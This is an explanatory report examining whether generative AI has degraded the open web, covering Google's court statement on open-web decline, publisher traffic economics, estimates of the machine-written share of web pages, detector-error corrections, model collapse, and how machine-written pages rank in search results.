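# Has Generative AI Degraded the Open Web and the Commons of Human-Written Knowledge?

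## How the open web was paid for, and what damage from AI would look like

The open web is the part of the internet that anyone, and any search engine, can read without payment or login. It includes blogs, forums, reference works and a good share of the news, and much of its value comes from what people wrote for one another. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, publishers, volunteers and researchers have argued over whether generative AI, software that writes text on request, is degrading it. On September 5, 2025, Google appeared to concede that something was, when its lawyers told a federal court in Virginia that "the open web is already in rapid decline".

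In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema had ruled in the advertising case that Google illegally monopolized two of the tools that websites use to sell ad space, and the Justice Department wanted the company to sell them. Google's lawyers replied that a forced sale would speed up a decline of the open web that was already under way. Search Engine Land's *Google can't decide if the web is thriving – or dying* printed the full sentence, which ends with the publishers who rely on "open-web display advertising revenue", meaning the banners and boxes around the text of ordinary web pages. The line spread quickly because Google executives had spent months insisting that the web was thriving. Dan Taylor, the company's vice president for global ads, answered that the lawyers had meant display advertising, not the web as a whole. On September 9 Google told the court that it had used "open web" as shorthand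 "in a handful of instances", as Business Insider's *Google really doesn't want you to think the open web is in decline* reported, and filed a corrected version. In its post-trial brief that November, Google (2025) referred to "the decline of open-web display advertising".

The explanation holds up. PC Gamer's *The fact is that today the open web is already in rapid decline* includes the sentence just before the disputed one, which is about the boom in connected television (ads in streamed programs) and retail media (ads that shops sell on their own sites). The statistic behind the claim also measures advertising. Open-web display fell from over 40 percent of the ad impressions that advertisers bought through Google's AdWords tool in January 2019 to 11 percent in January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google warns open web advertising faces rapid decline amid breakup demands*. That share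 could have fallen even if open-web display advertising grew, and nearly four of those six years passed before ChatGPT existed.

The correction did little to reassure publishers. Jason Kint, who heads their trade association Digital Content Next, told Business Insider that one could validly call it a "distinction without a difference". Brinkema had earlier found that digital advertising, which pays for so much that people read for free, is "the lifeblood of the Internet". The Justice Department's *Plaintiffs' Revised Notice of Proposed Remedies* (2025) opens with that passage. In her September 2026 remedies ruling she refused the breakup, and according to Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (2026), one consideration was that AI might threaten the "stability and growth" of open-web display ads. Google's filing is therefore evidence that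 one source of money for open pages is losing ground to other kinds of advertising, though Google was trying to avoid a breakup when it made the filing. The filing is not evidence about whether people now read or write less.

### Pages in exchange for visitors

For about two decades the web ran on barter. Sites let search engines copy their pages, which cost the sites almost nothing, and got visitors in return. A search engine's crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically, copied the pages into an index. When someone searched, the engine ranked the copies, showed a title and a line or two from each, and sent the searcher to the site. Google has said it sends sites billions of visits a day. Agarwal and Sen, who ran an experiment on Google's results page, list what a visit can bring a publisher: advertising revenue, subscriptions, data about readers, brand recognition and a relationship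 that may last. Peyronnet's *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) calls the arrangement an implicit contract.

This arrangement depends on searchers clicking through to websites. An AI Overview, the AI-generated answer that Google usually places above the links on its results page, draws on the same copied pages and can leave the searcher with no reason to click. A chatbot that reads web pages to compose its reply can do the same. The trend began earlier, as Google had been answering simple questions, such as the weather, on its own page for years.

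Losing visitors affects commercial and volunteer sites differently. A newspaper or recipe site pays its writers and needs visitors to earn the money back. Wikipedia and the programming site Stack Overflow rely on unpaid contributors, who write for reputation, because strangers once helped them, or because they want an answer to a question of their own. Visits from search engines earn these contributors nothing, but a small share of visitors donate, or fix an error and stay. For this reason, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) predicts that a fall in traffic will also reduce the number of contributors.

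Stack Overflow and the discussion site Reddit are mixed cases because they are companies that sell advertising beside text that volunteers wrote. The difference also matters for remedies, since payment from an AI company can replace a publisher's lost ad revenue but does little for a volunteer who no longer has readers.

### Lost readers, lost writers, cheap text

A hypothetical page costs 80 dollars to write and draws 10,000 visits, each worth one cent, so it makes a profit of 20 dollars. Search engines send 6,000 of the visits. If AI answers remove 40 percent of those, the page loses 2,400 visits, its revenue drops to 76 dollars, and it is no longer worth writing. The public then loses the whole page, even though 7,600 visits, about three quarters of the original audience, would still have come. The page becomes unprofitable once it loses more than 2,000 visits, a third of its search traffic.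 It would still be worth writing if its profit margin were higher, or if AI tools cut the cost of writing it below 76 dollars. The average fall in traffic is therefore a poor guide to how many pages disappear, which depends on how many were close to break-even.

A publisher in this position can also put the page behind a paywall or block the crawlers, and Peyronnet models which publishers would do so. Let *e* be the share of a page's value that the answer engine keeps without sending a visit back. A publisher of quality *θ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, earns *r*(1 − *e*)*θ* by staying open to crawlers. By closing and living on subscriptions or licenses, it earns *ωθ* − *κ*. Here *r* and *ω* are what each option pays per unit of quality, and *κ* is the fixed cost of closing. No publisher closes until *e* passes 1 − (*ω* − *κ*)/*r*. With invented values of 100 for *r*, 60 for *ω* and 20 for *κ*,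 that threshold is 60 percent. At 80 percent, every publisher of quality above 0.5 has closed. The best publishers close first, because subscriptions and licenses pay more for better work while the cost of closing stays the same. Counting the remaining pages would therefore miss much of the damage. The model covers only publishers who live on traffic, so it does not apply to Wikipedia.

Volunteers can also stop contributing because a chatbot solves their problems. A programmer who works through a bug on a public forum leaves an answer for others, which doesn't happen when a chatbot solves the bug in private. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar built an economic model of this effect in 2026, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) appraises that model. If people cut their own effort sharply as AI improves, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, AI answers get worse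 because they draw on that stock, and society can settle into a state with little shared knowledge. If professional duty or curiosity keeps people working things out, this collapse is unlikely. The outcome depends on how sharply people cut back, which the original model does not estimate.

Kallel and El Louadi add that a drop in public posts may only mean that the reasoning has moved to private chats and company wikis. This is a fair point about human knowledge in general, but a weaker one about the open web, because an answer in a private chat doesn't help later readers. A better objection is that chatbots may answer the routine questions and leave people more time for the hard ones. Peyronnet cites a model in which AI handles the easy tasks and overall quality can rise.

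Cheaply produced text can do harm even where nobody stops reading or writing. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform where AI lets creators produce material at much lower cost that users can hardly tell from human work. This material can displace human work until users engage less and the platform's profit falls. On the wider web, good pages may stay online but become harder to find among imitations, while the total number of pages could keep rising. The share of machine-written text on the web is a poor measure of damage by itself, because plenty of that text is useful, for instance when an expert with poor English uses a model to publish what she knows.

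### How the damage could come back to AI

AI answers depend on the sources they may weaken. Question-and-answer forums supply material for training and testing models, as *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) points out, so a long decline in posting would hurt AI developers too. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) describe a "curse of precision", in which a good model leads writers to rely on it, their work becomes more alike, and training on that work makes the model worse, even though people keep supplying new material.

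Peyronnet applies the loop to the whole stock of pages open to crawlers. As *e* rises, new writing, which visits fund, adds to the stock more slowly. Old pages also lose value faster, because publishers move toward perishable material such as live feeds, which is harder for an engine to extract. The two rates are equal at a threshold level of *e*. Below it the open web is smaller and poorer but stable, and above it the stock dwindles toward nothing. A single engine that planned for the long run would stay below the threshold. Several competing engines would move up toward it, since each keeps the gain from its own extraction and bears only a fraction of the loss. These results are theorems, and they don't show how near the real web is to the threshold. The loop would also run at different speeds for different kinds of knowledge. An assistant can report on last night's council meeting only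 if somebody attended it, whereas a trained model retains much of the older knowledge it has already read.

### What would count as degradation

The claim that AI has degraded the web requires evidence that people read or write less on it than they would have without AI, and that this loss is larger than what readers gained from AI answers.

A simple before-and-after comparison cannot show how much of a decline AI caused, because some of the declines began earlier. Questions on Stack Overflow, for example, were already falling before ChatGPT. Researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in a similar unaffected one. Suppose posts on one forum fall from 100 a day to 70 after a chatbot appears, while posts on a comparable forum whose users cannot get the chatbot fall from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is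 the difference between the two declines, or 20 posts a day. One team used this method to compare Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese counterparts, since ChatGPT was not readily available in those countries. The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the chatbot. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers can only check whether the trends were parallel before the chatbot appeared.

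A randomized experiment requires fewer assumptions than a comparison of sites or countries. Chance decides who gets the AI answer, so the groups should be alike on average and any later difference can be attributed to the answer. Agarwal and Sen ran one with a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for some users. The Washington Post ran another on its own site search in the fall of 2024, and *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyzes it with a sample of 37,561 readers. In the Post's experiment, the proportion of readers who got AI answers varied by day, and the two groups differed slightly before they searched, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates. The larger limitation is that both groups searched the same archive. Such a test measures how AI answers change readers' behavior, but not whether losing clicks leads publishers to produce fewer articles. To study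 that, researchers have to compare sites or countries.

The second finding, on readers' gains, is harder still. If each of the 2,400 searchers who skipped the invented page saved 30 seconds, they saved 20 hours in total. That may well be worth losing one page if ten other sites explain the same thing. If the page was the only account, later searchers and the AI both lose it. Peyronnet assumes that users always prefer the direct answer and still finds that the best level of extraction for society is below the collapse threshold. That level can also be above zero, so in that model some shrinkage of the open web can be worthwhile, though the calculation leaves out publishers' losses. Evidence on actual gains is thin. Agarwal and Sen surveyed their participants after two weeks and found no measurable improvement in how they rated their searches, but such a survey could easily miss savings of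 a few seconds at a time.

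## How much of the web is now machine-written

Between April and October 2026, four teams published estimates of how much text on the web a language model had written or substantially revised, ranging from 10 percent to about 50 percent. The estimates differ mostly because the teams counted different things. A count of every page online includes years of text from before ChatGPT, which a count of new articles leaves out. The rest of the difference comes from the detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether a machine wrote it, and from how each team handled the detectors' mistakes.

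### Old pages, new pages and articles

Three of the four teams took their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the crawlable web about once a month. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 24 percent of the pages in the last snapshot contained machine-written text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), used 490,000 English pages from 49 snapshots and put the share at 10 percent in July 2026. Both figures describe everything online at the time, counting old and new pages equally.

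Old pages lower such a figure, because hardly anyone published machine-written text before ChatGPT. When Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages with a publication date after its release, the share rose to 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages have a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English pages in each of 33 months from August 2022 to May 2025, choosing pages that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, had saved for the first time that month. By mid-2025 their detector classed 35 percent as machine-written, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. The match with the Pew figure is partly luck, since the 35 percent covers pages that were new in 2025, while Pew's figure pools almost four years of dated pages. Dolezal's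 team also took only one page per site, so a five-page blog counted as much as a newspaper with a million pages.

The highest estimate comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), which also covers the narrowest group of pages. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies get traffic from search engines. It sampled 55,400 English articles and list-style posts dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and averaged the results of three detectors. The share of new articles that were mostly machine-written was 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, reached 48 percent after two years, and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. The sample included only pages with a tag in their code that identifies them to search engines as articles. Sites add that tag to attract search traffic, so the sample probably leans toward commercial publishers, who have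 the most to gain from cheap text.

| Source | Pages counted | Date | Machine-written share | Corrected for detector error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | 24% (English only: 33%) | Yes |
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% | No |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% | No |
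| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages newly saved by the Internet Archive, one per site | Mid-2025 | 35% | No |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly machine-written | First quarter of 2026 | 50% | No |

Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took Graphite's plateau as a sign that machines had not taken over. Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 in the two years before. The two findings are compatible, because the machine-written share of the whole web can keep rising for years after the mix of new articles has settled. Suppose a web of 1,000 human-written pages replaces 160 old pages with new ones each year. If models write 30 percent of the new pages, the machine-written share of the whole grows by 4.8 points in the first year. If they write half, it grows by 8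 points. Graphite's plateau also does not cover shops, company pages or other languages.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Detectors err in both directions. The sensitivity of a detector, *s*, is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *p*, is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. If *t* is the true machine-written share, the detector will flag a share *f* of all texts:

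*f* = *t* × *s* + (1 − *t*) × *p*

The true share of machine-written pages is *t* = (*f* − *p*)/(*s* − *p*), where *f* is the share of pages a detector flags, *s* is its sensitivity and *p* is its false-positive rate. If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03 flags 10 percent of pages, the true share is 0.07/0.87, or about 8 percent. Out of 1,000 pages, about 80 are machine-written. The detector catches 72 of them but also flags about 28 of the 920 human-written pages. More than a quarter of its flags are wrong, even though it classifies about 96 percent of pages correctly.

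The correction can also raise the figure. Visokay and colleagues used Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs that caught only 36 percent of machine-written texts in tests on languages other than English. With that sensitivity and the same false-positive rate, a flagged share of 10 percent would mean a true share of 21 percent.

The right values of *s* and *p* for ordinary web pages are hard to determine. Visokay's team set Open Pangram's threshold so that it would flag 1 percent of human-written test texts. On web pages from before 2022, when machine-written text was still rare, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. To check that these were mistakes, the team ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The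 errors cluster by site, so page templates may be triggering the detector.

For the correction, they estimated false-positive rates from these old pages, separately by language, page length and type of site, and sensitivity from texts of known origin. A statistical model combined the two and accounted for the uncertainty in both. The reported range for August 2026 is 22.9 to 24.4 percent. The estimate stayed between 22.3 and 24.2 percent in the other versions of the model that let the error rates change once after 2021. It rose to 27.7 percent when no change was allowed, but that version fitted the data much worse.

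That narrow range depends on the assumption that the error rates changed only once. In a small pilot, the team let the false-positive rate drift gradually instead. The data could not distinguish the two versions, but the pilot estimated that between 9 and 22 percent of the latest pages were machine-written, with the share falling toward the end. The results can differ this way because a rise in flags can mean either more machine-written pages or more mistakes on human ones. The recent acceleration therefore depends on the assumption too. Figures from Bestvater and colleagues give some support to the acceleration. The flagged share of .com pages rose by about one point every half-year from 2023 to 2025, then by 2.7 points in the first half of 2026, to 9.4 percent. Over the same period it stayed near 1 percent on .edu and .gov pages, which would be odd if the detector had started to misjudge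 human writing everywhere.

A second detector, Binoculars, was meant as an independent check on English pages. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. In recent snapshots, however, it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Visokay and colleagues conclude that Binoculars performs barely better than chance on web pages, so their estimate rests mostly on Open Pangram. All four teams used at least one Pangram detector, so a blind spot in Pangram's approach would affect them all. The best evidence against such a problem comes from Graphite, where detectors from two other companies, GPTZero and Copyleaks, showed a similar trend. Graphite's error rates averaged below 2 percent, both for human articles wrongly flagged and for machine-written articles missed. However, a model had written all of its machine-written test articles from start to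 finish, and articles that a person has reworked may be harder to catch.

### Why two counts with the same detector disagree

Visokay's team and Pew's team both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages collected about a month apart. Visokay's team estimates that 24 percent was machine-written, and Pew's team estimates 10 percent. Pew counted only English pages, however, and the gap is wider for those, because Visokay's team puts the English figure at 33 percent.

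Much of the gap comes from which pages each team kept. Visokay's team reduced every page to its main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters left, about 80 English words. Only 58 percent of archived pages met this minimum. The others were mostly menus, login screens and pages with almost nothing to read. Pew Research Center set no such minimum, so its total includes many pages with too little text for a detector to judge. If 58 percent of English pages also met the minimum, and none of the dropped pages were machine-written, the machine-written share would fall from Visokay's 33 percent to 19 percent of all English pages.

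Visokay and colleagues make a similar adjustment and estimate that the detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English pages. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10 percent, but 10 is below it. Two of Pew's choices probably account for some of the remaining gap of 3 to 9 points. Pew ran the detector on all the text on a page, including menus and footers, which may have diluted machine-written passages. It also set the cut-off to match Pangram's commercial detector. With that setting, Open Pangram flagged only about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5 percent in Visokay's setup. A setting that produces fewer false alarms usually also misses more machine-written text. Neither team ran both methods on the same pages, so the size of each effect is unknown.

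Pew's 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of the machine-written share of everything a crawler collects, but the higher figure is better for pages with something to read.

### Mostly at the edges

Machine-written text is less common on well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues divided sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high when many other well-linked sites link to a site. The top tier includes WordPress.org, Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. In August 2026, 11.6 percent of its pages contained machine-written text, compared with 27.5 percent in the bottom tier. The bottom tier holds 90 percent of all sites, including small businesses, local groups and personal pages. Differences in language, page length and web address (.com or .gov, for example) explain almost none of the gap.

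The two least connected tiers account for 79 percent of the growth since December 2021, but they also hold about 70 percent of the pages, so they would have accounted for most of the growth even if it had been uniform. The machine-written share rose by 24 percentage points in those two tiers and by 16 in the rest, which is a better sign that it grew faster among less connected pages. The share was 29.5 percent on .com pages and about 6 percent on .edu and .gov pages.

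For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a Pangram detector on 186,000 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1 percent as at least partly machine-written, and somewhat more than half of those as fully machine-written. The flagged share was 1.7 percent at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3 percent at smaller papers. Weather reports had the highest rates of any topic, and some chains relied on AI far more than others. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

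These counts weight every page equally, although people read some pages more than others. Over the whole study period, the best-connected tier held about 4 percent of the pages but 30 percent of the PageRank, which roughly measures how often someone following links at random would land there. This suggests that less than 24 percent of what people read on the web is machine-written, although PageRank doesn't measure visits. The counts also don't show what the machine-written text replaced, if anything. When a dog walker has a chatbot write her home page, the commons of human knowledge loses little, whether she previously had no page or paid a copywriter for one. The loss is more serious when a small-town paper replaces reporting with machine-written health news, but both cases count the same in these figures.

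### Has the writing got worse?

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common complaints about machine-written text. For each complaint, they chose a measure, averaged it over each month's sample, and checked whether the average rose or fell with the machine-written share across the 33 months.

The evidence supported two complaints. As the machine-written share grew, pages became more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive in tone (0.56). On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, machine-written pages scored 0.070 for similarity to one another and human-written pages scored 0.053. The machine-written score is about a third higher, but both are close to zero, so most pages had little in common. Machine-written pages also scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. Subject matter may explain part of both differences, since companies wrote cheerful and rather similar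 marketing copy long before chatbots.

The team found no clear support for the other four complaints: no significant rise in false statements, no fall in links to other sites, no increase in padding and no loss of variety in style. Most of the American adults they surveyed believed all six complaints, and 83 percent agreed that individual writing styles were disappearing.

These null results are weak evidence that no harm occurred. With only 33 monthly data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 60 percent of the time. For style, the measured correlation was 0.24, and the data are compatible with anything from slightly below zero to about 0.54. That range includes a loss of stylistic variety as strong as the loss of variety in meaning that the team found. The measure of style was also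 crude, as it compared which three-letter sequences two pages shared.

The accuracy test had even less chance of finding a problem. Fifty fact-checkers each assessed up to five claims from each of five pages, which comes to at most 1,250 verdicts, or 38 a month. At that sample size, a single false claim changes a month's error rate by more than 2.5 percentage points. If 5 percent of the claims on human-written pages were false and 10 percent on machine-written pages, the difference would be serious. But with a machine-written share of 35 percent, the monthly average would rise only from 5 to 6.75 percent, which is less than one extra false claim among the 38.

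Correlations over time, including the positive ones, have a further weakness. The machine-written share climbed through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily over those three years, such as the kinds of sites the Internet Archive saved, would also correlate with it. Comparing individual texts avoids this problem. Russell and colleagues did so for news and found invented claims in 41 percent of the articles that their detector labeled fully machine-written. Such articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain invented claims. That is much stronger evidence of an accuracy problem, at least in newspapers, than the web-wide null result is against one.

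### Machine-written text as training data

Language models learn largely from text that developers select from archives such as Common Crawl, so machine-written pages published today are part of the material for future models. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts the result that made this a well-known worry. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on model-generated text caused "irreversible defects". Rare events in the original data disappeared and the model's behavior narrowed, an effect researchers call model collapse.

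Models trained on the output of other models lose rare facts partly by chance. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand sentences that people write, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If the model then produces 1,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact, and the successor can't recover it. Over repeated rounds, rare phrases drop out one by one while common ones survive. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the mathematical end point of a loop with no human text, where the model produces a single output forever. Developers speed up this loss if they make a model favor its most probable words, because it then generates fewer rare ones.

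Human pages from before 2022 are still online and in archives, and people continue to write new ones, so the web does not work like this loop, in which each generation learns only from the previous model's output. Much of the later research therefore studies mixtures of human and machine-written text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs for a broad range of simple models that mixing in human data reduces collapse. Adding machine-written text to the original human text, instead of replacing any of it, limits how far a model can drift. Models have also kept improving while machine-written text spread, so nothing like the 2024 result has yet shown up in practice.

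Accumulating data in this way can prevent collapse, but *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that it does not make a model better from one round to the next. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that a machine-written share of just 0.1 percent can stop a model from improving as it gets more data. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results on avoiding collapse, which concern models that get steadily worse rather than models that stop improving. How much human text is enough remains unsettled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of human text do not prevent collapse, and that more is needed than earlier work implied.

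None of these results can be converted directly into a safe percentage of machine-written text on the web. The theory deals with text that a model generated, while the web counts include pages that a person wrote and a model revised. The counts are also by page, whereas models learn from words. Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text on 30 percent of long pages but only 15 percent of short ones, so the share of all words that are on affected pages is probably above 24 percent. Dolezal and colleagues expect any damage to fall on the first stage of training, when a model reads huge amounts of web text, because later stages mostly use data produced for the purpose. They also consider it an open question whether collapse happens when the text comes from many models instead of one.

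Developers could filter out machine-written text, but *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that most proposed remedies assume a developer who controls the whole loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels showing which text is reliable. Someone who downloads the web has none of these and needs a detector, which will make errors. If 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and the detector has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.03, filtering leaves 24 machine-written pages among about 760, or 3 percent, and removes 23 human-written ones. For languages other than English, with a machine-written share of 17 percent and a sensitivity of 0.36, about 12 percent of the remaining pages would be machine-written.

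## What Google's results now contain

Readers mostly see the few web pages that a search engine shows them, so a good enough search engine would keep most poor machine-written pages out of their way. Even before ChatGPT existed, people complained that Google did a bad job of filtering out low-quality text, which then came from other sources.

### Product reviews in 2022 and 2023

In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues tested that complaint on 7,392 searches for product reviews, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". Between August 2022 and September 2023, they repeatedly collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Google (through Startpage, which passes on Google's results). They looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader follows one and buys something. A site that relies on commissions can profit from publishing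 many thin reviews that rank well.

Affiliate links appeared in 29 percent of Google's results, compared with 2.35 percent of pages in a large sample of the web. Part of that gap exists because the searches asked for reviews. ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages almost entirely by matching words, is a fairer comparison. On the same searches, 18 percent of its results had affiliate links, though it searched a smaller collection and found fewer reviews. Within the commercial results, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive wording.

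Google updated its ranking system several times that year. Spam sites often vanished after an update, and affiliate pages then slowly rose in the results again. By the end, Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam, but the pages returned by all three search engines used a less varied vocabulary. The team did not run a detector for AI-generated text, so the study cannot show how much of this text came from a language model. Spammers also have unusually strong reasons to target product reviews, so the findings may not hold for other searches.

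*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), a later study of other searches, found that only 36 percent of the pages Google returned for a search in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024. Yet the three core updates and two spam updates that Google completed during the study had little effect on the average quality of the sites, although an average can hide changes for particular searches. Neither study covers the period since January 2025, when machine-written text has spread fastest. Newer research mostly counts the machine-written pages in the results without rating their quality.

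### Machine-written pages in the top results

The two main counts of AI content in Google's results come from companies that sell search marketing services. Ahrefs sells software for tracking and improving search rankings, including the AI detector it used for its count. Graphite is an agency that also estimated that half of new articles are machine-written.

Law's *Google Doesn't Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Ahrefs, 2026) started with a million pages that ranked in the top ten for 100,000 searches in June 2026. Ahrefs had copies of about 300,000 of them, and about 150,000 had enough text to test. In positions one to three, 5.3 percent were entirely machine-written. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covered English articles and list-style posts from the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in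 June 2025. It classed 14 percent of these pages as machine-written, and 7 percent of those in first position.

Graphite's higher figure isn't directly comparable with the 5.3 percent, because Graphite counted every article with more than half its text machine-written, while the 5.3 percent covers only pages that were entirely machine-written. If Ahrefs' pages are also counted from the halfway mark, its share for the top three positions is 17.8 percent, higher than Graphite's. In tests, Graphite's detector wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written articles and missed 0.6 percent of machine-written ones. Correcting for both errors lowers the 14 percent to about 10, and the 7 percent in first position to about 3. Law gives no error rates for the Ahrefs detector.

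If Google's ranking ignored every difference between machine-written and human-written pages, machine-written pages would have the same share of its results as of the web. Visokay and colleagues put their share of the web at 33 percent, counting English pages with a reasonable amount of text. Out of 1,000 such pages, 330 would be machine-written and 670 human-written. If 178 of every 1,000 top results are machine-written and 822 human-written, a machine-written page is less than half as likely to get there as a human-written one. But Visokay's figure includes pages that a model only revised. Counting every page on which Ahrefs found at least 20 percent machine-written text raises the share in the top three positions to 45 percent, which is higher than the share of the web. Because the two estimates come from detectors with different cut-offs, they cannot settle whether machine-written pages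 are less likely to rank well.

Graphite compares its 14 percent with its estimate for new articles. This also exaggerates the filtering, because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT. If 60 percent of the ranking articles were that old, the 14 percent would amount to 35 percent of the newer ones.

Comparisons within a single study are more reliable, and they show that Google filters out machine-written text only partially. Graphite took search terms for which both human-written and machine-written articles ranked, picked one of each at random, and found that the human-written article tended to rank higher. In the Ahrefs data, pages with at least 80 percent machine-written text made up 8.4 percent of results in first position and 11.7 percent in tenth. In a separate sample, Google had indexed 40 percent of such pages, compared with 49 percent of pages with little or no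 machine-written text. Pages with low or moderate amounts of machine-written text appeared in search results two to three times as often as pages with more.

This does not mean that Google detects AI text. Its stated policy is to accept such text unless the main purpose is "manipulating ranking in search results". Law suspects that Google is reacting to poor quality, which often accompanies heavy use of AI, and adds that the sites concerned may be newer or less established. Links could also explain the pattern, since Visokay and colleagues found machine-written text to be rarer on well-connected sites, and a search engine that merely favored those sites would show less of it. Ahrefs and Graphite reported similar figures, but Ahrefs told marketers that Google doesn't punish AI content, while Graphite told them that AI content doesn't perform in search.

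A filter that relies on a site's reputation has a weakness, because a new owner can inherit that reputation. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) searched Bing for 10,000 how-to titles from wikiHow between February and August 2025. They classified each site from 15 of its pages, since a detector's mistakes on single pages tend to average out. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6 percent were mostly machine-written, and 44 percent of searches returned at least one such site in the top ten. Two thirds of these sites already had pages in the Internet Archive before 2023. Some had switched to machine-written text, and others were abandoned addresses that someone had reused. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos.

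Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than the rest, at a median position of 12 compared with 11. The result doesn't transfer directly to Google, because Bevendorff's team had found Bing much more vulnerable to review spam. The true share on Bing is probably higher than 13.6 percent, because He and Govindan used Binoculars, which did badly in Visokay's study and detected none of the sites they generated with several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

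Monitoring Google from outside may also be getting harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade-press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing some of the usual sites with social media and forum pages. Ahrefs estimated that this affects 5 to 20 percent of result pages, depending on the tracking company. Its own June sample predates the change, but later counts may be affected.

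### Synthetic pages in a laboratory

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) at the search company NAVER simulated how a search engine would perform if machine-written pages outnumbered human-written ones. They call it "retrieval collapse" when machine-written pages take over search results and low-quality or malicious pages then follow.

The team took 1,000 questions with known answers and fetched ten pages for each from Google. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap language model, then wrote 20 new articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten Google pages. The team instructed it to write as a search marketing specialist and work in distinctive keywords from those pages. They added one article per question in each of 20 rounds, raising the synthetic share of the candidate pages from zero to 67 percent. A ranking program picked the ten best pages,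 a model wrote an answer from them, and a stronger model checked it against the known answer. The team used two versions of the ranker, one that matched keywords and one that used a language model to judge relevance.

| Synthetic share of candidate pages | Synthetic share of top ten, keyword ranker | Synthetic share of top ten, language-model ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | Correct answers, language-model ranker |
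|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% | 68% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69% | 70% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 68% | 70% |

In the last row, about eight of the ten pages the ranker picked were synthetic, but a random pick from the 30 candidates would already have included between six and seven. The preference for synthetic pages was clearest at the halfway point, where the rankers chose seven or eight and a random pick would have included five.

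Accuracy held steady because the synthetic articles repackaged what the human pages already contained. The checking model rated 67 percent of them correct, compared with 52 percent of the Google pages, so a summary of several sources was often better than any one of them. This doesn't harm someone reading a single answer, but 20 articles made from the same ten pages add no new facts and could crowd out an eleventh page that has some. Yu and colleagues call this state "deceptively healthy". They measured how many results were synthetic, not how varied the information was, so the loss of variety is their inference. A simulation by Graphite also suggests a loss of variety. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* (2026), models that relied on machine-written reference pages became increasingly likely to make the same recommendations.

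In another run, the team had a model write articles without using the Google pages and replace correct names and figures with plausible wrong ones. At the same 67 percent share, these articles took almost none of the top ten places with the language-model ranker. With the keyword ranker, they took 19 percent, and correct answers fell from 68 to 66 percent. The rankers were much better at excluding bad pages than at retaining the original ones.

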